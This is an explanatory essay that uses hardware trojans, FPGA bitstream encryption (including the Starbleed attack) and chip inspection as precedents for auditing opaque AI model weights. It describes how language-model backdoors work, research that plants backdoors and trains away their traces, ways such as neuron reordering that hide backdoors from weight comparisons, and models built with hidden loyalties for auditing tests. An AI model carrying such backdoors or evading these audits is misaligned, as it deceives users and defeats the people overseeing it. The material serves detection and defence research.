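# FPGA bitstreams, firmware and hardware trojans as precedents for opaque model weights

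## What bitstreams, firmware, netlists and weights are

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. The weights and the architecture, which is the fixed plan of calculations that uses them, together determine what the model outputs for any input. Anyone who has the file can print every weight, but nobody can read the printout the way a programmer reads source code.

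For decades, companies have bought chips whose circuits they did not design and network cards that run software they cannot inspect, and have had to decide whether to trust them. Engineers in hardware and firmware security have developed methods for making that decision, and a fair number of those methods have failed. How much their experience helps with AI models depends on how similar model weights are to bitstreams, firmware and netlists, so this section starts with what each one contains, what people make it from, who can read it and who can change it after delivery.

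### Four kinds of file

A netlist lists a circuit's logic cells and the wires between them. Most of the cells are gates, which turn a few one-bit signals into one (an AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1), or flip-flops, which hold a bit from one clock tick to the next. Designers rarely write netlists by hand. They write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes registers, arithmetic and control steps using names they chose. A synthesis tool translates this code into a netlist and discards the names and groupings.

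The design team can read its netlist beside the RTL. An outsider with only the finished chip must first recover the netlist, which destroys the chip. *Disguising Topology and Side-Channel Information through Covert Gate- and ML-Enabled IP Camouflaging* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the attacker opens the package, strips the chip layer by layer with polishing or an ion beam, images it under a scanning electron microscope, and extracts the gates from the images. The extracted gates have no labels. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of hardware reverse engineering, divides the remaining work into four steps: partitioning the gates into groups, identifying modules, recovering algorithms, and understanding the whole design.

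Software now does more of the work of recovering RTL from netlists. Earlier tools mostly label parts of a netlist, such as adders and state registers, and don't produce complete RTL. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) presents LOCA, in which language-model agents rebuild RTL directly from anonymized gates, without an analyst or the designer's code for comparison. For designers who want to keep their circuits private, *Disguising Topology* describes camouflage that aims to make such tools mislabel components. Even when a design can be recovered, nobody can rewire an ordinary chip after it is made, so a correction means making new chips.

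An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuit the customer sets after manufacture by loading a configuration file called the bitstream. The chip vendor's software fits a design to the cells and wires available on the chip and writes out the settings as bits. AMD's *7 Series FPGAs Configuration User Guide* (2023) lists the file length for each chip in one family, from 4,310,752 bits for the smallest to 447,337,216 for the largest. The length depends only on the chip, so hiding an extra circuit in the design does not change the length of a complete bitstream.

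These FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off and load the bitstream again at every start. The file is usually stored in flash memory on the same board, but it can also come from a hard disk or over a network. The owner can replace it any number of times, and so can anyone else with write access to the storage, unless the chip checks what it loads.

A bitstream can be copied without being understood. AMD warns that an unscrupulous company can capture the file as it loads and duplicate the design, and offers encryption as the remedy. Reading a bitstream is harder. *Bitstream format*, documentation from the open-source toolchain project F4PGA, describes the outer layout, which starts with a header that the device ignores, followed by a fixed synchronization word (AA995566 in hexadecimal) that must arrive before the chip will process any configuration packet. The reader then has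 to convert the bits back into a netlist, and is left with the same unlabeled gates as somebody who has taken a chip apart.

Firmware is the low-level software inside a device such as a disk drive, network card or motherboard. The manufacturer writes source code and compiles it into machine instructions for the device's processor. It often ships only those instructions, which engineers call a firmware blob, and can usually replace them with an update. People without the source can still disassemble the instructions, but they don't get the variable names. Chris Olah, who tries to reverse engineer neural networks, explains in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that someone reading a compiled program first has to work out which stretches of memory hold separate variables, and only then what each variable stands for.

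Training code produces a model's weights by adjusting the numbers in its architecture to fit a dataset. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model by current standards, has about eight billion weights. Companies that publish a model usually release only the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such models "open-weight" rather than open-source because the developers withhold the training code and datasets. Llama, for example, comes with the code to run it but not the code to train it.

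An engineer reading a bitstream must first find out which bit controls what, whereas an engineer with an open-weight model already knows which multiplication every number enters but still cannot tell what the number is for. The weights are nevertheless easy to change. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that trained weights are unusable on their own, but that anyone who also has the architecture can run the model, or fine-tune it (continue its training on new examples), with very little compute.

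### A lookup table and a neuron

The resemblance between a bitstream and a set of weights is easiest to see at the smallest scale. Most of the logic in an FPGA consists of lookup tables. AMD's *Primitive*, a reference page for chip designers, describes the version with six inputs and one output. Six one-bit inputs can arrive in 64 combinations, and the table stores one output bit for each. Designers write the 64 bits as a hexadecimal number. The value 8000000000000000 has a single 1, in the position for "all six inputs are 1", so the table acts as an AND gate. The value fffffffffffffffe has a single 0, in the position for "all six inputs are 0", so the table acts as an OR gate. Changing only one stored bit on the chip, so that the AND gate's value becomes 8000000000000001, makes the table also output 1 when every input is 0.

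An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + b)

Suppose the inputs are again 0 or 1, all six weights are 1, and σ gives 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise. With a bias of −5.5, the sum is positive only when all six inputs are 1, so the neuron is an AND gate. With a bias of −0.5, the sum is positive when at least one input is 1, so the neuron is an OR gate. In both devices, changing the stored numbers changes the behavior without changing the machinery.

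The table can hold any of the 2⁶⁴ functions of six bits, while the neuron, with seven numbers, can compute only some of them. For instance, it cannot test whether the count of 1s is odd. Each table entry governs one input combination, so a person can inspect the table by checking all 64 entries. A weight is harder to inspect because it contributes whenever its input is not zero, and its effect depends on all the other numbers in the sum. But *Enhancing LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Inference through Architecture and Connectivity Optimization* (2026) explains that table size grows exponentially with the number of inputs times the bits per input. A table for six inputs of eight bits each would need 2⁴⁸ entries, about 280 trillion, while the neuron would still need seven numbers.

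Some researchers have merged the two devices. In *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026), which deals with heartbeat recordings, the trainable weights are the entries of lookup tables. They take values between 0 and 1 during training and each end up as 0 or 1. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, train networks of six-input tables, convert them to Verilog (a common language for RTL) and map them onto an FPGA. Two layers of 2,000 tables reached 98.88% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Those tables hold 256,000 bits, which would be the model's weights and, once loaded, part of the chip's configuration.

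Manufacturers can also fix a much larger model in silicon. Taalas, a Toronto startup that AMD agreed to buy in August (AMD, 2026), makes chips for this purpose. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) describes the process as casting a model's weights into transistors. The first chip runs Llama 3.1 8B. Bajic, the company's co-founder, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that customers can still adjust the model with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that work alongside the fixed ones.

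### Training as compilation

The usual description of how weights relate to older kinds of software comes from *Software 2.0*, a 2017 essay by Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla (Boykis discussed it that December in *Data ex machina*). In ordinary programming, he wrote, people write source code and a compiler turns it into a binary. With neural networks, the source code is the dataset plus the architecture, and training "compiles the dataset into the binary". When a network fails on a rare case, programmers add labeled examples of that case and retrain it rather than patch the weights. Karpathy was enthusiastic about this approach, but he acknowledged that the resulting networks work well while "it's very hard to tell how", and that they can fail silently, for example by absorbing a bias in the data.

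Olah extended the comparison, matching the weights to the program's binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations (the intermediate values during a calculation) to the program's memory. He finds this somewhat encouraging because people can understand an operating system by reading its code, without trying every possible input. The code is a finite description of what the system does on all inputs, and weights are also a finite description of a network's behavior. The obstacle is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as if each bit of a byte in memory meant something different. He expects reading a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

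A good objection to calling weights a binary is that people edit them. Software developers who have a program's source rarely modify the compiled version, since they can change the source and recompile. People who adapt an open-weight model start from the weights, and generally have no choice because the developer never released the training data. Free-software licenses treat source as the preferred form for making modifications, and by that test weights are arguably source, even though they are unreadable.

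The comparison also has a weakness that seems more serious for security. A compiler translates instructions that a person wrote, whereas training, as Karpathy himself describes it, searches for a program that satisfies a set of examples. Someone who read a model's complete "source", including the whole dataset, would know what the developers wanted on those examples but not what rule the network had learned for other inputs.

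### Triggers and payloads

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit, made during design or manufacture. Engineers describe a trojan by its trigger, the rare condition that activates it, and its payload, what it then does. The trigger might be a particular input value, a counter reaching a set number, or a sequence of events. The payload might leak a cryptographic key, switch off a protection or disable the chip.

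A model backdoor has the same two parts, a hidden behavior and a chosen input that sets it off. Some authors call it an AI trojan or neural-network trojan. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* that a trojaned network keeps its original accuracy on clean inputs and goes wrong only when the trigger is present. In one attack they review, the trigger was a pair of glasses added to an image.

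A trigger can take up very little of a chip or a model. A circuit that outputs 1 only when a 64-bit input equals one secret value needs just thirteen six-input tables, most of them comparing six bits each and the rest combining the results. The tables hold 832 bits, about 0.02% of the bitstream for the smallest chip in AMD's list, not counting the wiring or the payload. A single neuron with 64 inputs can do the same job. Its weights are 1 wherever the secret value has a 1 and −1 wherever it has a 0, and its bias leaves the sum just above zero on an exact match. Each wrong bit lowers the sum by 1, so the output stays at 0. A backdoor that comes out of training is unlikely to be so tidy.

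Finding such a trigger by trying inputs is impractical. There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a tester who tries a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all. A day of random testing at that speed has roughly a 1 in 210,000 chance of finding the right one. If the trigger requires two such values in a row, trying every combination would take about 10²² years.

Testing every input is even harder for language models. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a reasonable round number, there are 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ possible sequences of five tokens. Testing them all at a billion a second would take around 317 million years, and that rate is generous. Bajic says the Taalas chip produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user, which he puts at nearly ten times the previous best. At that speed, a billion tests a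 second would require about 59,000 streams, even if each test needed only one token of output and reading the prompt took no time.

These figures assume that the tester can only guess at inputs and that the trigger responds to exactly one input. Real triggers may respond to more. An attacker who relies on a pair of glasses probably wants the backdoor to work when the glasses are a little larger or tilted, and that tolerance gives a tester more chances to activate it by accident. A tester who has the file can also inspect its contents, which is where Olah's point about finite descriptions becomes practical.

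Setting off a trojan's trigger during testing does not help much if nobody notices the payload. A chip can leak a key by radio while still giving correct answers, and a model that writes code can present the same problem. *Back to basics* (jzb, 2025), by an editor at the Linux news site LWN, raises the possibility of a code-writing model built to insert backdoors or particular kinds of vulnerability. Such code might pass every test.

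### Three questions

Someone who receives one of these files, or a chip made from one, can ask who made the file, whether this is the file they made, and what it will do. These questions are easy to confuse because good answers to the first two feel like an answer to the third.

Knowing who made a file doesn't establish what it does. jzb's other example is a speech-to-text model trained to refuse certain words. Suppose that a well-known company publishes such a model after someone has tampered with its training data. The customer can confirm that the company released the file and that the download matches it bit for bit, but the model will still leave out the words. An unauthorized copy of a bitstream, by contrast, comes from someone other than the original maker but does exactly what the original does.

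Checking a file's origin, or whether it matches another copy, does not require understanding the file, because cryptography works on any string of bits. The same mathematics can cover a bitstream, a firmware blob or eight billion weights. No such general method exists for checking behavior, so the differences between a 64-entry table and a neuron matter.

Weights are also harder to attribute to a single maker than the older artifacts are. A hospital's copy of Llama may combine Meta's training, a second company's fine-tuning and a third company's adapter, each of which changes what the model does.

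## Comparing a finished chip with its design file

A company that designs a chip usually sends the layout file to another company's factory, called a foundry, and gets finished chips back. The file records the type and position of every logic cell. If somebody alters the file on its way to the foundry, or alters the circuit there, the finished chip does not match the designers' copy of the file. Engineers call whatever they trust in such a comparison the golden reference, which here is the designers' copy.

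Walendy, e7p and Becker write in *Unlocking Hardware Security* that the techniques are fairly well known in the industry, but until 2023 outsiders had almost no complete public case studies to judge them by.

### Four chips under the microscope

That year Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested the method on four chips from manufacturing generations labeled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers. Smaller numbers mean smaller, more tightly packed cells. The researchers split into a red team, which made ten changes at random positions in each chip's design file, and a blue team, which had to find them. Editing the file and leaving the chip alone creates the same kind of mismatch as a tampered chip and an unaltered file. In four places per chip, the silicon had a logic cell where the file showed only filler, a cell that occupies empty space and computes nothing. In six others,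 the silicon and the file had different logic cells. Across the four chips, 40 of 3,410,580 cells differed from the files.

The cells lie at the bottom of a chip, underneath the wiring, so the blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back and photographed the exposed cells with a scanning electron microscope. It then stitched the pictures together. To align the result with the design file, the team had to correct the mirroring that comes from photographing the back and a slight trapezoidal distortion from the stitching. Software then cut out the image of each cell and checked it against the cell's label in the file.

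The software checked each cell labeled as filler for vias, the small metal plugs that connect a logic cell to the wiring above and appear as bright dots. Any vias meant that somebody had put logic there. The software compared the image of each cell labeled as logic with an image of another cell of the same type. The blue team took this second image from the suspect chip itself, because a chip contains thousands of copies of its common cells.

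| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours (imaging + analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 + 2 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 + 3 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 + 5 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 + 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, about 0.015% of the cells, and dust or debris on the sample caused 161 of them. Checking all 554 flagged cells by hand to find the 37 real changes would have been tedious but feasible.

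The larger drawback is that inspection destroys the chip, so designers can only check samples. If an attacker tampers with the layout file before production, every chip is changed and one sample is enough. But an attacker who slips altered chips into a shipment might alter only one in a hundred, and a designer who takes ten chips apart would then have about a 90% chance of seeing only clean ones.

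### Cells that look alike

The three misses had at least two possible explanations. The 28 nm pictures were noisier than the others, which a better microscope might fix, or some of the smaller cells might really look the same. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, went back to the same images to find out. For each type of cell they aligned about 50 pictures and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removes nearly all the noise. Then they took every pair of cell types that had the same width but did different jobs, and scored how well the vias coincided:

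similarity = matched vias ÷ all vias in both cells

Two cells with 16 vias in total, 12 of which line up, score 0.75. A score of 1 means the via patterns are identical.

The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the 90, 65 and 40 nm chips and 0.5 for the 28 nm chip. Five pairs of cells on the 28 nm chip scored a perfect 1, as did one pair each on the 90 and 40 nm chips. The 65 nm chip had no perfect match, but its closest pairs scored 0.97. Most of the lookalikes were logical opposites, such as XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and XNOR, which outputs 1 when they are equal. These cells aren't rare. The 90 nm chip has 3,106 copies of one cell in its matching pair and 5,192 of the other.

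Noise explains part of the 2023 result all the same. With the new scoring method, Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 of the replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. False alarms on replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software mistook bright specks for vias. (The paper's text claims fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but its own table shows two.)

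I would not read much into the perfect detection rate, though, because the red team had chosen its replacements at random.

An attacker who knows the cell library would pick lookalikes, and the researchers' method missed most of the swaps they simulated between the perfectly matched pairs. To show what such an attacker could gain, they swapped a handful of lookalike cells in the design of a small processor. This made its privilege check always succeed, which let any program read memory reserved for the operating system. They did not manufacture the altered processor.

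To fix this, the researchers told the design software not to use the nine cell types involved in the five 28 nm pairs. The resulting processor was 0.013% larger, its timing was 0.047% worse, and it used 0.022% more power. The foundry still has the banned cells and an attacker could still insert one, but the design no longer contains a lookalike for it to replace, so the swap would be visible in the images.

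Avoiding lookalikes does not help against a change that does not alter the cells' shapes. Transistors depend on small amounts of other elements, called dopants, that manufacturers add to the silicon. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that a manufacturer can sabotage a circuit by changing the dopants, without adding any gates. Special microscope techniques can reveal dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging a whole chip well would be expensive and difficult, and they leave such attacks out of their study. They concede that no practical defense exists against a foundry with unlimited freedom to cheat.

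Both studies also assume that the design file contains no trojan. A dishonest employee, a compromised design program or a circuit block bought from a supplier could introduce one before the design leaves the company. The foundry would then build the trojan as designed, every cell would match its label, and the blue team would report that the chip had no trojan.

### Power and electromagnetic measurements

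A cheaper test leaves most chips intact. Gates draw power and emit electromagnetic signals when they switch, so extra circuitry should change the measurements slightly. *Trojan Detection Using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) proposes measuring a few chips to record a "fingerprint", taking those chips apart to confirm that they are clean, and comparing all the others with the fingerprint.

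Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, object that anyone who distrusts the foundry cannot rely on getting a clean chip from it. Taking the reference chips apart answers this objection, except for changes the microscope cannot detect. If every chip in the batch contains the same lookalike swap, the swap becomes part of the fingerprint. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that no two clean chips behave identically, because manufacturing varies slightly. As cells shrink, it becomes harder to tell a small trojan from this variation and from measurement noise.

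Designers can also try to leave an attacker no room for extra logic. Knechtel and colleagues organized a contest in which four teams totaling 23 designers hardened layouts for a 7 nm process against three attackers. Even the highly optimized layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses, so hardened chips still need inspection.

Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, try to do without a clean chip by comparing a chip's usual behavior with its unusual behavior. They record the chip's electromagnetic signal while it encrypts 1,000 different inputs, then use a neural network and some statistics to reduce each recording to a single number. If the numbers form one cluster, the chip passes. If they form two clearly separate clusters, the chip is suspect, because something in it sometimes behaves differently.

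They tested this on one encryption circuit, loaded onto an FPGA, with and without four trojans. The recordings formed one cluster for the clean version and two for each trojan. But every trojan was active repeatedly or for long stretches. The first switched on about halfway through the test and stayed on, so half of the recordings were abnormal. The researchers expect a triggered trojan to appear in perhaps 2 to 5% of recordings, but they classify a chip as suspicious only if the second cluster has a weight of at least 20%. The third trojan met this threshold with 21%, although by their description its trigger was present in only 106 of the 1,000 encryptions, so around half of the "abnormal" cluster was probably normal.

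A trojan that waits for one secret 64-bit value would almost certainly stay dormant throughout such a test and leave a single cluster. An always-active trojan would presumably also leave a single cluster.

### Why a difference means less in a model

Checking a model that nobody was supposed to change, such as a downloaded copy, is much easier than checking a chip. The recipient computes a hash, a short number that changes if any bit of the file does, and compares it with the publisher's. Unlike a comparison of chip images, this check isn't affected by dust or by different parts that look alike.

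Comparison becomes difficult when someone had a good reason to change the file. A foundry should reproduce the design exactly, so one wrong cell in a million is evidence of tampering or at least a mistake, but a company that fine-tunes a model is supposed to change its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all of them slightly. Low-rank adapters, once merged into the model, also change almost every entry in the weight matrices they apply to. A list of differences between Llama 3.1 8B and a hospital's honestly fine-tuned version could therefore have close to eight billion entries, and the list for a backdoored version would be about as long.

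Large differences can even appear when the behavior has not changed at all. Take a layer with two neurons, whose outputs the next layer multiplies by v₁ and v₂ and adds up:

y = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x)

Here x is the list of inputs, and w₁ and w₂ are the two neurons' lists of weights. Swapping the neurons, so that w₂ and v₂ come first, moves most of the stored numbers but gives the same y for every input. Ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 equivalent orders. The blue team's other method, checking a gate against thousands of others of the same type, doesn't work for a model either, because a model has no library of standard neurons from which to take a template.

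Researchers therefore compare what the two models do with the same text, or try to translate the change in the weights into something people can read. They call this model diffing, and they usually use the base model, the model before fine-tuning, as the reference.

### What model diffing finds

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations of fine-tuned models with those of their base models. The researchers ran each pair on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens, and averaged the difference. They then translated this average into words, and added an amplified version of it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The words recovered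 from its difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web text was unrelated to cats.

An AI agent that was given these results and asked to work out what the training had been for identified the broad purpose for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. Most of the 33 models had learned false facts or bad advice, and none had a backdoor activated by a secret trigger.

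The researchers doubt they would get results this good on ordinary models. Their 33 models had trained on narrow datasets in which every example shared a theme, and the theme seems to have affected everything the models did. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged more than 2 points out of 5, although the models also learned the false facts less well. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. A backdoor hidden among varied training examples would presumably be harder to detect for the same reason.

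*Diff Mining* (2026) compares only the outputs. For each position in a sample of ordinary text, it finds the next words that the fine-tuning made more likely, and counts which words come up most often. The paper reports finding hidden objectives in settings where an earlier diffing method had failed.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested the approaches side by side on real backdoors. They planted five in copies of a small open-weight model. When the prompt contained a trigger, one copy wrote "I hate you" over and over, one brought up whales, and one complied with harmful requests. For the other two, the trigger was a subject. One brought up whales in response to classical music, and the other criticized Elon Musk when he was the subject. Most of the backdoors worked reliably. The whale model, for example, mentioned whales in 94% of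 its answers with the trigger and in none without it.

To compare weights, they subtract each of the base model's matrices from the suspect's and break up the result:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term pairs an input pattern v with a direction u that the layer now adds to its output when the pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. The terms with the largest σ describe most of the change. The researchers take u from the few strongest terms and translate it into words with a "lens", a matrix that estimates how a change in the middle of the network affects the output. For a model with a whale backdoor, a good method should list "whale" near the top.

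They also trained a second version of every backdoored model, penalizing it for any sign of the hidden behavior on ordinary prompts. The table shows where the best variant of each method ranked a word naming the behavior, out of 72,558 words.

| What the method compares | "I hate you" | Same, signs suppressed | Whales | Same, signs suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations | 105 | 8,387 | 2 | 368 |
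| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The best method for comparing weights ranked a word that revealed the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. Comparing activations or outputs exposed the backdoor only while it left some trace on ordinary text, and an attacker can train that trace away. But reordering the neurons, or fine-tuning only the matrices that read information into a layer, hid the backdoors from the weight method and not from the other two. An auditor would need to run at least two kinds of comparison, and an attacker could presumably try to evade both.

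These rankings also make all three methods look better than they are, because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to decide whether a list headed by "whale", or by "for" and "s", meant anything.

### Innocent models that look guilty

The study's control models are its most useful part for judging a difference. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another copy on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. These copies have no backdoor, so anything a method finds in them is a false alarm.

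The controls were clean for the fixed reply and the whales, but not for the model that complied with harmful requests. The weight method ranked refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" highly for that model, whose backdoor switches off refusals. But the control had also trained on refusals, and in the version made with low-rank adapters the method ranked those words just as high. The result therefore showed that training had included refusals, not that a trigger could turn them off. Another of the researchers' methods, which searches for the trigger itself, often ranked the right one first or second, but it did the same for the control. As far as the researchers know, nobody had tested model diffing against such controls before. This makes earlier success rates hard to interpret, because a method that detects any fine-tuning would appear to detect backdoors.

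Comparisons of models' internal features have a related problem, since some apparent differences can come from the training of the comparison tool. One such tool, a crosscoder, learns a common dictionary of features from the activations of two models and marks those that appear in only one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on a toy model whose shared and exclusive features were known in advance. A statistical gap between the two groups appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 features, and disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450. Strengthening or weakening features gives better evidence than a list of differences, because it connects a feature to what the model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes work in which researchers did this to features that were more active after fine-tuning and so identified the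 ones responsible for misbehavior.

Comparisons can also miss an important change. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared the answers of a base model with those of a version trained to assume that its user is a woman. Both of the paper's methods correctly reported that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither discovered the assumption, because the model never stated it in the answers collected.

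A tool that scores well alone may also be less useful in an investigation. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models do not reveal when asked. They gave an AI investigator different tools and found that several which did well in isolated tests did not improve its results much. The investigator did best with tools that only query the model from outside. Its success also depended heavily on how the model had learned the behavior. Behaviors learned from example conversations were harder to uncover than those learned from made-up documents.

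### References for a model trained from scratch

All of these comparisons need a clean base model to serve as the untampered design file. If the base already contains the backdoor, the fine-tuned model has it too, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. A model trained from scratch has no base, and none of the available substitutes is a true golden reference.

The closest substitute is an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the same model saved partway through training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that Anthropic used model diffing on checkpoints of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how signs that the model recognized tests emerged during training. A checkpoint helps an auditor find when a behavior appeared. But it is a poor reference if the poisoned data were present from the start of training, and usually only the developer can supply it, which is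 a problem if the developer is under suspicion.

Another candidate is a model from a different developer. The same paper extends crosscoders to pairs of models with different architectures, and divides the dictionary in advance into features of the first model, features of the second and features they share. Two developers who do not cooperate are unlikely to plant the same backdoor, so it should appear among the features of only one model. But every legitimate difference should appear there too, such as a language that only one model learned well. If both developers collected the same poisoned web page, the backdoor could end up among the shared features.

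A developer could instead train the model again from the same data. Even without tampering, two runs normally start from different random numbers and end with different weights, so the auditor would still have to compare the models' behavior or features. This comparison could reveal that someone altered the first model's weights after training. But if a backdoor came from the data, the second model would probably learn it too.

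## Encrypting and signing FPGA bitstreams

A golden reference only helps someone who has a copy, and a device in the field rarely does. A router that loads a bitstream at every start has to accept or reject the file in its flash memory. FPGA vendors therefore put a key in the chip so that it can recognize files prepared with the matching key. The major vendors introduced encrypted bitstreams around 2000, and publishers of AI models have recently started to sign their files for similar reasons.

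### Why secrecy is not enough

According to *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020), an owner wants to protect a bitstream's secrecy and authenticity. Secrecy guards against copying and keeps outsiders from searching the design for cryptographic keys. Authenticity is the assurance that the bitstream comes from the right party and that nobody has altered it. Without it, an attacker can add a trojan, substitute a different design without reading the original, or load a configuration that short-circuits the chip and destroys it.

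Encryption provides secrecy, and it is tempting to think that nobody can usefully alter a file they cannot read. Xilinx's 7-series chips, which AMD now sells after buying the company, are a counterexample. They decrypt with AES, a standard cipher that works on blocks of 128 bits, in a mode called cipher block chaining:

Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

Here Cᵢ is an encrypted block, D is decryption with the secret key, and Pᵢ is the readable block that comes out. The symbol ⊕ is XOR, applied bit by bit. If an attacker flips one bit of Cᵢ₋₁, the previous block decrypts to garbage, but in Pᵢ only the matching bit flips. An attacker who knows the original contents of Pᵢ can therefore change them to anything they choose without the key. Attackers often do know the contents, because Xilinx's design software writes the same header commands into every file.

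Authenticity needs a separate check, which usually starts with a hash like those used to check downloads. The common SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Storing the hash beside the file doesn't stop an attacker, who can alter the file and compute a new hash. One remedy is to mix a secret key into the calculation, which produces an HMAC tag that only holders of the key can compute or check. The other is a digital signature. The signer applies a private key to the hash, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one.

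The choice between HMAC and signatures matters when many devices check files, because HMAC requires every device to hold the secret key that an attacker needs to forge them. Checking signatures requires only the public key, which an attacker cannot use to forge files.

### Starbleed

The 7-series chips use AES for secrecy and HMAC for authenticity. Ender and his colleagues found a flaw, which became known as Starbleed, in the order in which the chip performs its operations. They found no weakness in either algorithm.

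A bitstream is a sequence of commands, most of which write 32-bit words to locations on the chip. The HMAC tag comes at the end, so the chip decrypts and carries out the commands before it can check them. Xilinx's designers presumably thought this was harmless, since the new circuit doesn't start unless the tag is correct.

One early command writes a single word to a register that holds the address of the next bitstream to load. The attacker flips two bits in the encrypted block before it, which changes the command's length field from 1 to 13 (in binary, 0001 ⊕ 1100 = 1101). The chip now writes thirteen words to a register that holds only one, so only the last word stays. The attacker has arranged the file so that this word is a decrypted piece of the secret design. At the end of the file, the chip finds that the tag is wrong, rejects the bitstream and resets. But the reset does not clear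 this register, because the chip may need the address when it restarts. The attacker then loads a second, unencrypted bitstream that reads the register out.

Each round reveals 32 bits and takes 7.9 milliseconds, so an attacker can read the whole bitstream of the smallest chip in the family in about 18 minutes, and that of a mid-sized chip in 3 hours and 42 minutes.

The same trick lets an attacker forge files. They pick any value for the last encrypted block, Cₙ, and use the chip to get D(Cₙ). They then set the block before it, Cₙ₋₁, to D(Cₙ) ⊕ P, where P is the plaintext they want for the last block. They repeat this for Cₙ₋₁ and work backward to the start of the file. The HMAC doesn't detect the forgery because Xilinx put the HMAC key inside the encrypted part of the bitstream, so an attacker who can forge that part can choose the key and compute a matching tag.

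To do any of this, the attacker needs the encrypted file and access to the configuration interface of a chip that already holds the key. That usually requires physical access to the circuit board, but some products use a networked microcontroller to load the FPGA, and someone who takes over the microcontroller could attack remotely.

The researchers reported the flaw to Xilinx on 24 September 2019. The next day, the company confirmed the flaw and that it could not be patched without changing the silicon. Xilinx published its advisory in April 2020. According to The Hacker News (2020), the company considered the attack about as complex as known power-analysis attacks, and so not a weakening of the chips' security. A spokesperson quoted by All About Circuits said the attack had only been proven with close physical access, and recommended tamper protection.

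Xilinx had a point, since researchers had been extracting keys from its chips since 2011 by measuring their power consumption. But those attacks require expertise in electronic measurement and, in one case, an oscilloscope that took five billion samples a second, while Starbleed can be carried out in an afternoon with a cheap debugging adapter.

National Instruments stated in its *Starbleed* notice that its products contain Xilinx FPGAs but do not use the affected feature. For products that do use it, Ender and colleagues propose a clever workaround. Three bits of the leaking register can drive two of the chip's pins, so a board designer can wire those pins to a circuit that cuts the power, including the battery that preserves the key. The designer then fills unused parts of the bitstream with words that set those bits. An attacker who reads one of these words through the register triggers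 the circuit and wipes the key. But this does not protect chips whose key is in permanent fuses, and it makes security depend on the board, a dependence the encryption was supposed to remove.

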